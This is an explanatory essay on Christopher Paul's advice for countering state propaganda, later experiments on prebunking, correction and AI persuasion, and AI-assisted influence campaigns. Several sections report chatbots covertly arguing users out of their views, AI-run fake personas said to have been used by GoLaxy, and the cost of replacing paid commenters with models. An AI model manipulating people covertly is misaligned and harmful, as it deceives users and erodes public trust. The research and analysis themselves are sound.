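# Christopher Paul's recommendations for countering state disinformation and influence operations

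## The five suggestions of the 2016 "Firehose of Falsehood" paper

Christopher Paul is a social scientist who studies propaganda and how governments can respond to it. He worked at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, from 1996, and has held the United States Marine Corps Chair for Information at the Naval Postgraduate School since 2023, according to an undated author biography, AbeBooks' *Christopher Paul*. His best-known work is a short paper written with Miriam Matthews, a behavioural and social scientist at RAND. In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Paul and Matthews (2016) described how Russian propaganda had changed since the country's 2008 incursion into Georgia, asked why the new methods might work, and made five suggestions for opposing them.

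Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a target audience believes or does. It may use disinformation or true stories that serve its purpose. The "firehose of falsehood" is Paul and Matthews's name for high-volume, rapid and repetitive propaganda spread without regard for truth or consistency. A correction, or debunking, rebuts or retracts a false claim after people have met it. Forewarning tells people, before they meet a piece of propaganda, that others will try to mislead them and how. Researchers later adopted the word "prebunking" for forewarning that also explains or refutes a false claim or a manipulation technique.

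The paper predates today's generative AI, the models that produce text, images, audio or video on request. Paul and Matthews were writing about broadcasters, website editors and paid commenters. Their reasons matter here as much as their suggestions, because the reasons determine how much of the advice holds when software does that work for almost nothing.

### Four features and why they might work

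Government and defence writing on influence had traditionally stressed truth, credibility and the avoidance of contradiction. Russia ignored these principles and still seemed to have some success. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016), an account of a talk Paul gave in Pittsburgh that December, quotes him on the question behind the research: "Why does this work?"

The most obvious feature of Russian propaganda is its volume. In 2016 it reached people through the state broadcaster RT, through dozens of websites that hid or played down their link to Russia, and through paid commenters who worked to a daily quota. Many of the social media accounts involved were inauthentic, meaning they hid who or what ran them. To explain why this might persuade anyone, Paul and Matthews cite experiments that the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty published in the 1980s. Several sources persuade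 people better than one, especially if they give different arguments for the same conclusion. People assume that separate sources have looked at a matter from different points of view, so they think more about the message.

That finding depends on the audience taking the sources to be independent. A reader who knew that one government was behind ten websites would have little reason to count them as ten sources, so the disguise matters. The same part of the paper also reports that when people care little about a subject, the number of arguments can sway them more than the quality. People also trust sources that resemble them, and when information is plentiful they tend to favor what other users say over what experts say. Some of this comes from research on consumer decisions and online ratings, which is quite different from foreign policy. Volume also helps in a simpler way, by using up the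 audience's attention and making people more likely to see the message somewhere.

Propagandists who don't check facts can also publish first and keep repeating themselves. Being first helps because people are more likely to accept the first information they receive on a topic, and then to favour it when later messages conflict with it. Repetition helps because people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen or heard it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect. Paul and Matthews cite evidence that this happens even with preposterous stories and urban legends, and that people with little interest in a topic are more likely to treat familiarity as a sign of accuracy. People also process familiar arguments less carefully, and often fail to notice when they are weak.

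Propaganda can also persuade people without being true, though this is less intuitive. Russian propaganda often contains a good deal of truth, but its makers also invent events, evidence and sources. Paul and Matthews explain the persuasiveness of falsehoods partly by the sleeper effect, in which a message from a source of low credibility becomes more persuasive over time. A reader may discount a claim because it appeared on a dubious site, then weeks later remember the claim but forget where it came from. Retracted information can also continue to shape people's reasoning after they learn that it was false.

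People also judge credibility by surface cues. Viewers may trust a programme as they would real news if it has a news desk, a presenter and guests billed as experts, and Paul and Matthews think this is what makes RT and the Russian news outlet Sputnik so insidious. In courtroom simulations, witnesses who gave more details seemed more credible, even if the details were trivial. People are also more likely to believe false claims that fit what they already believe or make them angry, afraid or disgusted.

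Inconsistency is the hardest of the features to explain, because people would seem unlikely to believe sources that keep changing their story. Russian outlets give different accounts of the same event, and when one account fails, the propagandists drop it and try another. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 came down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russian sources offered many theories about how the aircraft was shot down and who was responsible, very few of which Paul and Matthews considered plausible.

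"The Russian 'Firehose of Falsehood' Propaganda Model" argues that audiences can forgive a source for changing its account. If people see or assume a good reason for the change, the new message can persuade them more than it otherwise would. They also have more confidence in a source that appears to have weighed several views. Other features of the model can make up for the credibility lost through contradiction, since many sources with many arguments are persuasive, and viewers of something that looks like news may judge today's version without giving much weight to yesterday's. Rival accounts of MH17 can still deflect blame from Russia even when they name different culprits.

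This is the weakest part of the case. Paul and Matthews themselves cite research in which inconsistency damaged persuasion because people took the trouble to scrutinise conflicting messages from the same source. They also don't settle how contradictions add up for a single prominent figure such as Vladimir Putin. And a person who hears a speaker explain a change of mind is in a different position from a viewer who is given many theories about an air disaster and no explanation of why yesterday's was dropped.

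In his December talk, Paul gave another account of the same behaviour, which doesn't depend on anyone believing the theories. According to RAND's report of the talk, he argued that propagandists put out many explanations, questions and accusations to obscure and distract, and to see which rumours catch on. He described the result by inverting a proverb: "A falling tide sinks all boats." If most sources seem untrustworthy, people will also discount the few that are trustworthy. The difference matters for planning a response, because persuasion leaves a false belief that someone can try to correct, while a person who has given up on finding out what happened to MH17 holds no such belief.

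### The evidence behind the paper

Paul and Matthews call their work a "concise, but not exhaustive" review of the literature on influence and persuasion. They described Russian practice, largely from journalism and reports by research institutes, matched each feature to findings from psychology, and inferred that the features have "the potential to be highly effective". They did not run an experiment or survey an audience, so they were right to write in the subtitle only that the model "might" work.

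The paper does not measure what Russian propaganda achieved. Its closest figure for the propaganda's reach is RT's own claim of more than a billion page views online, which Paul and Matthews repeat with an "if true", and page views don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Nor do they compare people who had seen the propaganda with people who had not. Later researchers have at least measured the spread of such material. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, present a Clemson University study that tracked a Russian campaign's fabricated stories through social media and into Google searches.

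The laboratory findings are still relevant. Repetition makes statements seem truer in experiment after experiment, so it probably does so at least sometimes outside them. But Paul and Matthews attach the condition "all other things being equal" to their claim about volume, and outside a laboratory other things are rarely equal. A viewer of RT may also watch other channels, argue with relatives and hold political loyalties that matter more than any broadcast. The findings are a reason to expect some effect, but they don't show how large it is or how much a government should spend on opposing it.

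The research also supports some of the suggestions much better than others. Paul and Matthews cite psychological studies for what they say about rebuttal and forewarning, but none for countering effects, competing, or turning down the flow. Those three are strategic arguments that may be good, but the experiments in the first part of the paper do not establish them.

### The five suggestions

Paul and Matthews's first suggestion is not to rely on rebuttal. They write that nobody should expect to beat the firehose with "the squirt gun of truth". Making up facts takes less time than verifying them, so the true account tends to arrive second and has to displace the false one. Even when a correction reaches people, it seldom has much effect, because they later have trouble remembering which account was true.

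This is not advice to stop correcting falsehoods. Paul and Matthews say that some effort must go into it, and Paul told his Pittsburgh audience that the US government has an obligation to rebut fiction with fact, though doing so won't solve the problem, according to RAND. For the cases where a correction is necessary, the paper lists three conditions that make it work better, all from a 2012 article by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues:

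- People receive a warning at the time they first meet the false claim.
- Whoever issues the correction repeats it.
- The correction supplies an alternative story to fill the gap that the false one leaves.

A case like MH17 illustrates the last of these conditions. A bare denial that a particular culprit shot the aircraft down leaves listeners without an explanation for the crash, so the discredited story is still the only one available. A correction that also explains who did fire, and from where, gives them an alternative. The condition about early warning is harder to separate from the next suggestion, because anyone able to warn people at the moment of first exposure has already done most of what that suggestion requires.

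That suggestion is to forewarn audiences, or "put raincoats on those at whom the firehose of falsehood is being directed". Paul and Matthews see two ways of doing this. One is to give people correct information first, so that the disinformation has to overcome a first impression, as a retraction normally does. The other is to show people how propagandists try to manipulate them, without fighting each specific manipulation. Here they rely on a finding that people who resist an attempt at persuasion come away with their existing beliefs reinforced. Presumably, a person who already accepts a false story and resists a rebuttal may also end up believing the story more firmly.

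Getting the truth out first requires anticipating what the lie will be about, which officials may be able to do before an election or a military exercise. After a sudden event such as the downing of MH17, investigators need time to establish what happened, while propagandists can spread their stories immediately. Officials can still give a more general warning about such events, that many contradictory stories will appear and that their purpose may be to confuse. Paul and Matthews say only that forewarning is "perhaps" more effective than refutation, a claim that later experiments have been able to test.

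Under this heading, "Firehose of Falsehood" calls for more robust and better publicised efforts to expose Russian propaganda sources. This follows directly from the psychology, since exposure removes both the disguise and the false appearance of many independent voices. The paper also proposes sanctions, fines or other barriers against propaganda that passes itself off as journalism. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, had sanctioned RT for biased or misleading programmes, but the paper argues that more was necessary. Such a penalty may alert the public, but it also restricts broadcasters and raises questions about free expression that a warning label does not.

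The third suggestion is to counter the effects of propaganda rather than the propaganda itself. Paul and Matthews note that propagandists want to accomplish something, usually a change in attitudes, behaviour or both, and suggest working against that change. Their example is Russian propaganda meant to undermine the willingness of citizens in NATO countries to respond to Russian aggression. They propose finding ways to strengthen that willingness, instead of the usual reaction of collecting the false claims and refuting or blocking them. The measures they mention are building support for a response, encouraging solidarity and a shared identity with the NATO members under threat, and reaffirming international commitments.

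Nothing in that list mentions a Russian claim. The effort succeeds if the public is willing to respond, however many falsehoods remain in circulation. A citizen might still believe a false story about Ukraine, for example, but support the defence of an ally. This approach helps when there are too many falsehoods to answer, but the false beliefs remain and may do harm in some other dispute.

Paul and Matthews see two advantages in the approach. Governments can set priorities by ignoring propaganda whose effects do not concern them, and they can consider means other than information that might frustrate the propagandist's aim. However, they first have to identify that aim. The NATO example states it, but real cases are less clear. RAND's account of the December talk describes what Russia hoped to gain by meddling in the 2016 US presidential election as unclear, and Paul thought the goal might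 have been just to "create a little mayhem". If the intended effect is general distrust, there is no single attitude to restore, and a government that people have learned to distrust is badly placed to change their minds.

The fourth suggestion is "Compete!" Paul and Matthews want NATO and the United States to increase the flow of persuasive information to selected audiences, to produce effects that support NATO and US objectives. They do not want the United States to run its own firehose or answer each Russian message with an American one. The suggestion follows from their argument about effects. Once a government knows which attitude or behaviour it cares about, it should actively try to influence that attitude or behaviour rather than leave the audience to the other side.

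Paul and Matthews admit that the contest is unequal, since resource constraints and policy, legal or ethical barriers may put the Russian propagandists' tools out of reach. Paul was blunter in Pittsburgh: "It's really tough for us." According to RAND's summary, spreading disinformation in return would violate American values, and so would censorship. The paper's psychological argument makes this disadvantage harder to dismiss, because it attributes a good part of the firehose's strength to volume, speed and freedom from fact-checking, and a government that checks its facts gives up some of the speed. Paul and Matthews reply only that the American government and NATO already have various ways to inform and persuade chosen audiences. They do not say which agency should use them or on what budget, though Paul took up the organisation of government in later work.

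The fifth suggestion is to turn off the flow, or turn it down, by technical means. If an enemy is using the firehose during active hostilities, or if a contest over propaganda has escalated into wider information warfare, Paul and Matthews would consider jamming, corrupting, degrading, destroying or usurping the propagandists' means of reaching an audience. The measures they list range from aggressive enforcement of internet and social media companies' terms of service to electronic warfare and cyberspace operations. In the short list of recommendations that accompanied the paper, they mention attacks on the means of dissemination only "in the context of active hostilities".

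Enforcing a company's rules against fake accounts is very different from jamming a broadcaster, and Paul and Matthews say little about how far a democracy at peace should go between these two measures. Earlier in the discussion, they point out that because propagandists use so many channels, taking one off the air or discrediting one misleading voice achieves proportionately little. Technical measures would have to reduce the total volume of propaganda, and keep reducing it as the propagandists opened new outlets.

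## Experiments on early warnings, corrections and AI persuasion

Paul and Matthews suggested that forewarning was "perhaps" more effective than refutation, and psychologists have since tested both on tens of thousands of people. Much of this work builds on inoculation theory, which likens a warning to a vaccine. Seeing a weak version of a misleading argument, along with a reason to reject it, should help people resist the full version later. The American Psychological Association's 2025 consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which refutes a particular false claim in advance, from technique-based inoculation, which teaches people to recognise methods common to many false claims, such as emotional manipulation.

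### Warnings about claims and about techniques

The protection people gain from being warned about a specific claim weakens within weeks. In one experiment in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (2025), participants read an inoculation message about the scientific consensus on global warming. They then saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about the human cause, either immediately, about 10 days later or about 30 days later. The message still seemed to offer some protection after 30 days, but less than at first, according to *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary by the non-profit Faunalytics. Reminders that refreshed people's memory made the protection last longer, so a government that warns voters months before an election should expect to repeat the warning.

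Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) reported in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* that a warning about a manipulation technique had effects that lasted for months. They placed a 19-second advertisement in the Instagram feeds of 375,597 UK users aged 18 to 34. It warned of emotional manipulation and gave the example of a fake headline linking yoga to a "terrifying" cancer. Between one and ten days later, 403 users from the treatment group and 403 from a control group answered a one-question poll about another headline. About 60% of the treatment group's respondents recognised the manipulation, compared with 38% of the control group's. In a second poll five months later, the gap was still 22 percentage points.

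These figures probably overstate the video's effect. Only about 1% of users answered the poll, and the treatment group included only people who had watched at least half of the advertisement, who may already have been more interested in manipulation. Instagram's advertising tools also do not allow full random assignment. Van der Linden and colleagues note that in an earlier YouTube field study with random assignment, similar videos improved recognition by only 5 to 10% within a day.

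Recognising manipulation in a quiz is also easier than noticing it unprompted while scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, 2025) ran four experiments with 3,832 participants, who watched either an inoculation video or an unrelated one partway through a simulated feed. The YouTube researchers had developed the inoculation video, which lasted about a minute and a half. When the feed contained real posts, the video made almost no difference to what people liked, shared or lingered over. It reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when the feed consisted entirely of posts invented to test the one technique the video covered. When the researchers added invented posts that used other techniques, such as personal attacks, the effect on sharing disappeared.

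That is a serious problem for technique warnings as a defence against the firehose, which mixes true stories with false ones and uses many techniques at once. The real posts were a somewhat unfair test of the video, because a post can be emotional without being manipulative. But the video also failed with invented posts that were clearly manipulative, once they were shown alongside other posts.

This approach should work better than fact-checking against AI-written falsehoods, because software can produce new claims faster than anyone can check them, while the techniques stay much the same. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, catalogued the techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims and used the results to brief participants. In their experiment, 749 American adults rated, from 1 to 7, the believability of true claims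 and false ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The full briefing widened the gap between the ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. For claims that participants found unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points, and the confidence interval only just excluded zero.

The briefing may help people who have little relevant knowledge, but the benefit is small and uncertain. Participants rated the claims immediately after the briefing, so it is unclear how long any benefit lasts.

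### Before or after the false claim

Paul and Matthews wanted to reach people early because first impressions are hard to dislodge. If only first impressions mattered, a message should work better before a false claim than after it. Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*. Their 2,683 participants read 36 news headlines, half of them false. Different groups saw a "true" or "false" tag immediately before, during or immediately after reading each headline. A week later, everyone judged the headlines again without tags.

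Tags shown after a headline reduced mistakes by about 25%, compared with 9% for tags shown during reading. Tags shown before the headline increased mistakes by about 7% in one experiment and reduced them by 6% in the other. Brashier and colleagues explain that someone who has already judged a headline receives the tag as feedback, which people remember well. This fits Paul and Matthews's worry that people forget which account was true, but it suggests tagging headlines afterwards, the opposite of their remedy.

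A one-word tag is a weak form of inoculation, however. Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, compared fuller messages among 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. Participants read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a warning about misleading techniques before the article, and others read a refutation after it. Both messages roughly halved the odds that people would strongly agree with the false claim. The share who agreed with the claim was about three percentage points lower after a refutation than after a warning. Participants answered during the same experiment, so the result applies only to the short term.

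Some participants also learned that the message came from the European Commission. Overall this made no significant difference, but among people with little trust in the European Union, the correction reduced the article's credibility less when it named the Commission. The researchers measured trust at the end, when the experiment itself might have affected it, so this evidence is tentative. Still, it gives governments a reason to consider having someone else deliver their corrections.

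Neither comparison supports the idea that forewarning is inherently better than correction. But the experimenters delivered every correction promptly and to exactly the people who had seen the falsehood, which no government can do. There is still a practical argument for warning early, because a late correction reaches only part of the audience. The evidence supports using both methods where officials can.

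The 2016 paper was also too pessimistic about how corrections affect beliefs. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* (2025), a review, lists detailed rebuttals among the most consistently supported ways to reduce false beliefs. A less encouraging review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* (2024), cites a meta-analysis in which corrections of misinformation about science had no significant overall effect. It also cites evidence that corrections may be 60% less effective against real-world misinformation than against stories that researchers made up.

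Bruns and colleagues corrected real misinformation about science and saw agreement with it fall, which is hard to reconcile with the more pessimistic review. One likely reason for the difference is that their participants had just read the article, while the review mainly covers people who already believe a falsehood. A claim someone read a few minutes ago is probably easier to correct than one they have accepted for years. Audiences long exposed to state propaganda are more like the people in the review.

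A correction can change a belief without changing an attitude, since a person can accept that a story about a politician was false and still dislike the politician as much as before. Brashier and colleagues asked whether headlines were accurate, and Bruns and colleagues asked about agreement, credibility and sharing. Neither group measured whether a correction changed anyone's opinion of a government or their vote. Evidence about belief in headlines is therefore only very indirect evidence about public willingness to defend a NATO ally, the example Paul and Matthews use.

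### Whether warnings breed distrust

People who constantly hear about manipulation might come to distrust honest news too. Warnings would then add to the "falling tide" of trust that Paul feared Russian propaganda would cause, according to RAND's account of his 2016 talk.

To test whether a warning helps people tell true items from false ones, researchers can ask about both. If belief in both falls by the same amount, people have only become more suspicious. Their discernment has improved if the gap between the two widens. Guo and colleagues report that an early reanalysis of experiments with inoculation games found more scepticism without better discernment.

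A much larger reanalysis came to the opposite conclusion. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Their method measures people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news separately from a general tendency to call everything unreliable. Games and videos both improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious overall. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls the result a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis, which covered only eight studies. Sander van der Linden, who worked on the Instagram campaign, co-wrote the 2026 meta-analysis, so a similar result from researchers with no stake in inoculation would be welcome.

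The experiment with AI-written claims had a similar result. Average belief in true claims was almost identical whichever briefing participants received, at 5.08 or 5.09 out of 7. Guo and colleagues also briefed language models. Information about persuasion techniques made one of them, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, less likely to accept true claims, but adding a reminder that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false reversed this effect. People did not seem to need the reminder, but it takes only a sentence and seems a sensible precaution.

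This is a good but incomplete reply to the objection. Experiments often use similar numbers of true and false items, but Brashier and colleagues point out that true headlines far outnumber false ones on social media. Suppose that 95 out of every 100 stories are true, and a warning leads a reader to reject an extra 10% of the false stories and 1% of the true ones. The reader's discernment would improve, but for every hundred stories, the warning would lead them to reject nearly one true story and only half a false one. Paul was also talking about trust in sources over a long campaign, which is hard to judge from ratings of a few headlines.

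### AI as persuader and corrector

The propagandists of 2016 needed paid commenters to argue with people one at a time. Chatbots can now do this better than trained humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compares AI models with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and gave about 15 pence more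 on average after talking to AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasion was more closely related to the number of checkable claims in a conversation than to the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up. This supports Paul and Matthews's argument that quantity persuades, although they described many apparently independent sources, and here a single speaker made many claims.

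When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI persuasion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

A warning beforehand also weakens AI persuasion considerably. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, this warning reduced the change in political attitudes by about 48%, without a significant loss of trust in generative AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared different disclosures among 1,500 UK adults. An "AI-generated" label had no meaningful effect, probably because nearly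 everyone already knew they were talking to AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions and persuasive aim, their attitudes shifted by 6.3 points instead of about 13.

These are some of the clearest results in favour of forewarning, and they fit the 2016 advice to tell people how propagandists manipulate them. Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked about as well as one that also revealed which side the chatbot would argue for. Nobody running a covert campaign will disclose its aims, but a newspaper or a government could issue a general warning without knowing who was behind a particular bot. In both papers, participants saw the warning just before or during a conversation, and a warning read weeks earlier may do less.

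Outside experiments, people rarely agree to a long argument with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Since chatbots cannot force users into such conversations, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies. In *Where is all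 the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues that the results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world.

The 1-point figure shouldn't be applied directly to state propaganda, because the covert chatbot dealt with one policy and waited for its user to raise the subject, while a propagandist chooses the subject and can repeat the message through many accounts. Eight weeks is also a short time. If every eight weeks added another point, a year would add six or seven, which could decide a close referendum. If the effect faded as quickly as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, it might never grow much beyond the first point or two. A short survey experiment can't tell which of these would happen, because participants typically have only one conversation. Researchers also can't easily find a comparison group in a country where nearly everyone has seen the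 same propaganda for years.

Chatbots change people's votes less than their attitudes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) describes an experiment in which American supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points towards Donald Trump after talking to a chatbot that favoured him. Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points in the other direction. The effects were weaker but still visible a month later, and the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Other political acts may be easier to influence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that AI can get people to sign petitions and donate money.

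Defenders can also use AI to persuade. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. A chatbot can respond to a person's particular reasons and offer another explanation, which a short fact-check cannot easily do. A later study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), reports the limit described in its title. If that is right, the chatbot has to correct each new false story separately, although it can do so cheaply.

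Warnings about AI could make chatbots less effective at correcting false beliefs. Orchinik and Rand note that people who distrust AI are less persuaded by it, and they leave to later research whether their warning also weakens beneficial persuasion. The correcting chatbot also depends on people choosing to talk to it, and someone satisfied with a false story has little reason to do so.

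## Paul's 2020 forecast about AI and the record of AI-assisted campaigns

In January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul published the article *Artificial Intelligence and the Manufacturing of Reality* with Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND. They predicted that propagandists would use AI to exploit human weaknesses "at a scale, speed, and level of effectiveness previously unseen". The campaigns that researchers and AI companies exposed in 2025 and 2026 bear out much of what Paul and Posard wrote about scale and speed. There is far less evidence about effectiveness, because hardly anyone has measured it outside experiments.

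### The forecast

Paul and Posard start by observing that people act on what they believe about a situation, even when they are wrong. They cite a 2016 survey in which a third of Americans said the government was concealing what it knew about the "North Dakota Crash", an event the researchers had made up. This is less alarming than it looks, because the survey measured how readily people suspect their government when a questionnaire invites them to. Nobody had run a campaign about the crash, so the survey couldn't measure how much propaganda would add to that suspicion.

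Governments have long exploited such weaknesses, but slowly. The Stasi, the East German secret police, broke into people's homes to rearrange the furniture and sent compromising photographs to their families, until the victims could no longer make sense of their own lives. The Stasi had to research each victim carefully. Paul and Posard argue that AI could cut the cost of this kind of manipulation enough to use it on whole populations.

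In their account, the propagandist begins by gathering personal data, such as purchases, searches, social media posts and credit histories. Brokers sell some of it legally and hackers sell more. Software then looks for similar people, because a message that provokes one person should provoke others like them. This way, the propagandist doesn't have to study everyone separately. Accounts run by software deliver the messages and hold conversations. The software also records how people react and uses this to improve the next round of messages.

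This last step is modelled on the generative adversarial network, a technique best known in 2020 for producing deepfakes. One neural network, the generator, produces fakes such as pictures of faces, and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real photographs. Each improves in response to the other's successes, so the fakes keep getting better. Paul and Posard imagined the public in the discriminator's place. Bots would test messages on millions of people, and the system would learn from their responses which messages work. Some of those people might slowly change their attitudes or behaviour.

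The language models behind today's chatbots learn mainly by predicting text, without a contest between two networks. That doesn't weaken the forecast much, since a propagandist can test messages on the public whatever software writes them. The lack of clear feedback is a bigger problem. A discriminator gives a clear result on one question, instantly and millions of times, while a like or an angry reply shows that a post got someone's attention but not that it changed their mind. Software trained on such reactions would become good at provoking people. Training it to persuade them would require data on what they believed before and after seeing a post, which a covert operator can rarely get.

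Paul's later public remarks add little to this argument. In an April 2023 podcast interview, five months after ChatGPT's release, he still explained the danger in terms of bots, deepfakes and generative adversarial networks, according to the episode notes, Chattinn Cyber's *AI, Propaganda, and Lessons On Advanced Cybersecurity with Paul Christopher* (2023), which reverse his name. Chattinn Cyber also quotes him suggesting laws that would require labels on foreign propaganda or ban it, so that prosecutors could indict the people responsible.

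Paul now leads a fellowship in which Marines build AI tools, but the projects he describes in the Naval Postgraduate School's *Inaugural USMC-NPS AI Fellowship Advances AI Workforce, Applications* concern maintenance paperwork and security testing. Other RAND researchers have written about generative AI and propaganda, including Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023), whose *The Rise of Generative AI* deals with Chinese manipulation of social media.

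In July 2025 RAND published report RRA3157-1, which urges the US Defense Department to acquire generative AI for its own influence work. The researchers interviewed 18 experts and held a workshop with 24 people from the department's influence organisations. Neither RAND's summary, *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence for U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, nor the Information Professionals Association's *RAND Report Recommends Plan for DOD Influence Activities to Leverage Generative AI* names the authors, so there is no basis for attributing the recommendations to Paul. His published argument about AI and propaganda comes from the 2020 article.

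### Controlling accounts instead of content

Paul and Posard proposed placing the first line of defence at the social media account rather than restricting the AI itself. They reasoned that whatever technology comes along, people who produce inauthentic content "will always need a way to distribute their manipulative messages".

Governments could set standards for checking users' identities and back them with fines, tax breaks or a tax on companies for each new account. Companies could also tighten their checks voluntarily, or charge a nominal fee to open an account. The fee might be prohibitive for someone opening thousands of accounts, and the payments would leave a trail for investigators. Paul and Posard also wanted the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, to develop standards for reporting how many users are authentic.

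Paul and Posard acknowledged that companies had little reason to do any of this, because more active accounts bring in more advertising revenue, whether people or programs run them. They hoped that users who value authenticity would favour platforms that could offer it. That seems optimistic, because a person gains little by moving to a more authentic platform if their friends stay behind. Compulsory standards look like the stronger half of the proposal.

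The article treats the burden on honest users as a small inconvenience, which leaves out privacy and anonymous speech. An identity check or a payment can tie a name to everything an account posts. This matters most to people who criticise governments that might punish them. OpenAI's reports describe Chinese operators putting considerable effort into harassing dissidents abroad, and a platform's store of verified names would be very useful to those operators. A platform could reduce the danger by letting a separate organisation confirm that each user is a real person without passing on the name, though both the platform and the dissidents would have to trust that organisation.

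### What a day's comments cost

Paul and Matthews reported in 2016 that a paid Russian commenter had a quota of 135 comments a day, each of at least 200 characters. That comes to at least 27,000 characters a day, or about 6,750 tokens, the chunks of text by which AI companies charge. A token averages about four characters in English.

If a model costs $10 per million tokens, writing the day's 135 comments would cost about 7 cents. If the model also processes 1,000 tokens of instructions and post text for each comment, that adds 135,000 tokens and $1.35, for a total of $1.42 a day. A commenter paid $20 a day would cost 14 times as much. These prices are illustrative, but the commenter would be cheaper only if the model cost more than about $140 per million tokens. An operator who runs a freely available model on their own computers pays for equipment and electricity instead.

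In a footnote, Paul and Posard apply similar reasoning to Russia's activity before the 2016 US election. Russian operatives made about 80,000 Facebook posts over two years, apparently with little automation, and roughly 126 million Americans may have seen them. Paul and Posard suggest that with automation, the same engagement might take days or weeks and cost orders of magnitude less.

One difficulty is that, by their own figures, writing did not limit the campaign. Eighty thousand posts over two years is about 110 a day, fewer than the quota of a single paid commenter. A Facebook post with a picture takes longer to make than a comment, but a small team could still have produced them all. The operatives needed accounts and pages that people would follow, and readers willing to pass the posts on. Cheaper text provides neither, and it doesn't give readers more time. If people read the same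 number of posts as before and propagandists publish ten times as many, the average post gets a tenth of the readers.

Twitter identified six inauthentic networks aimed at the 2022 US midterm elections, and linked three to China and three to Iran. According to DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, the networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) received no likes. Renée DiResta, who studied such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, concludes that evidence of a campaign's effort does not show that it had an impact.

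### Campaigns exposed in 2025 and 2026

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with ties to the Chinese state, comes closest to what Paul and Posard imagined. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained its leaked internal documents and published their findings in August 2025. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy appears to have used generative AI to mine social media profiles and create fake personas that adapt their messages to particular audiences. The documents also include profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's "Smart Propaganda System" as more advanced than the crude troll farms that Russia used to run.

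The GoLaxy case includes personal data, tailored messages and software-run accounts, but no evidence that the system worked. Axios could not verify the documents, which the researchers had not released, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Public reports give no figures for how much the company posted or how many people read it, and a profile of a member of Congress does not show that anyone tried to influence that person.

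The alleged uses also predate some of the technology. GoLaxy is said to have worked on Taiwan's January 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. Axios lists DeepSeek's reasoning model among the company's tools, but DeepSeek did not release that model until January 2025. If GoLaxy did take part in those earlier disputes, it used older software, and the results would be little evidence of how well the newer system works.

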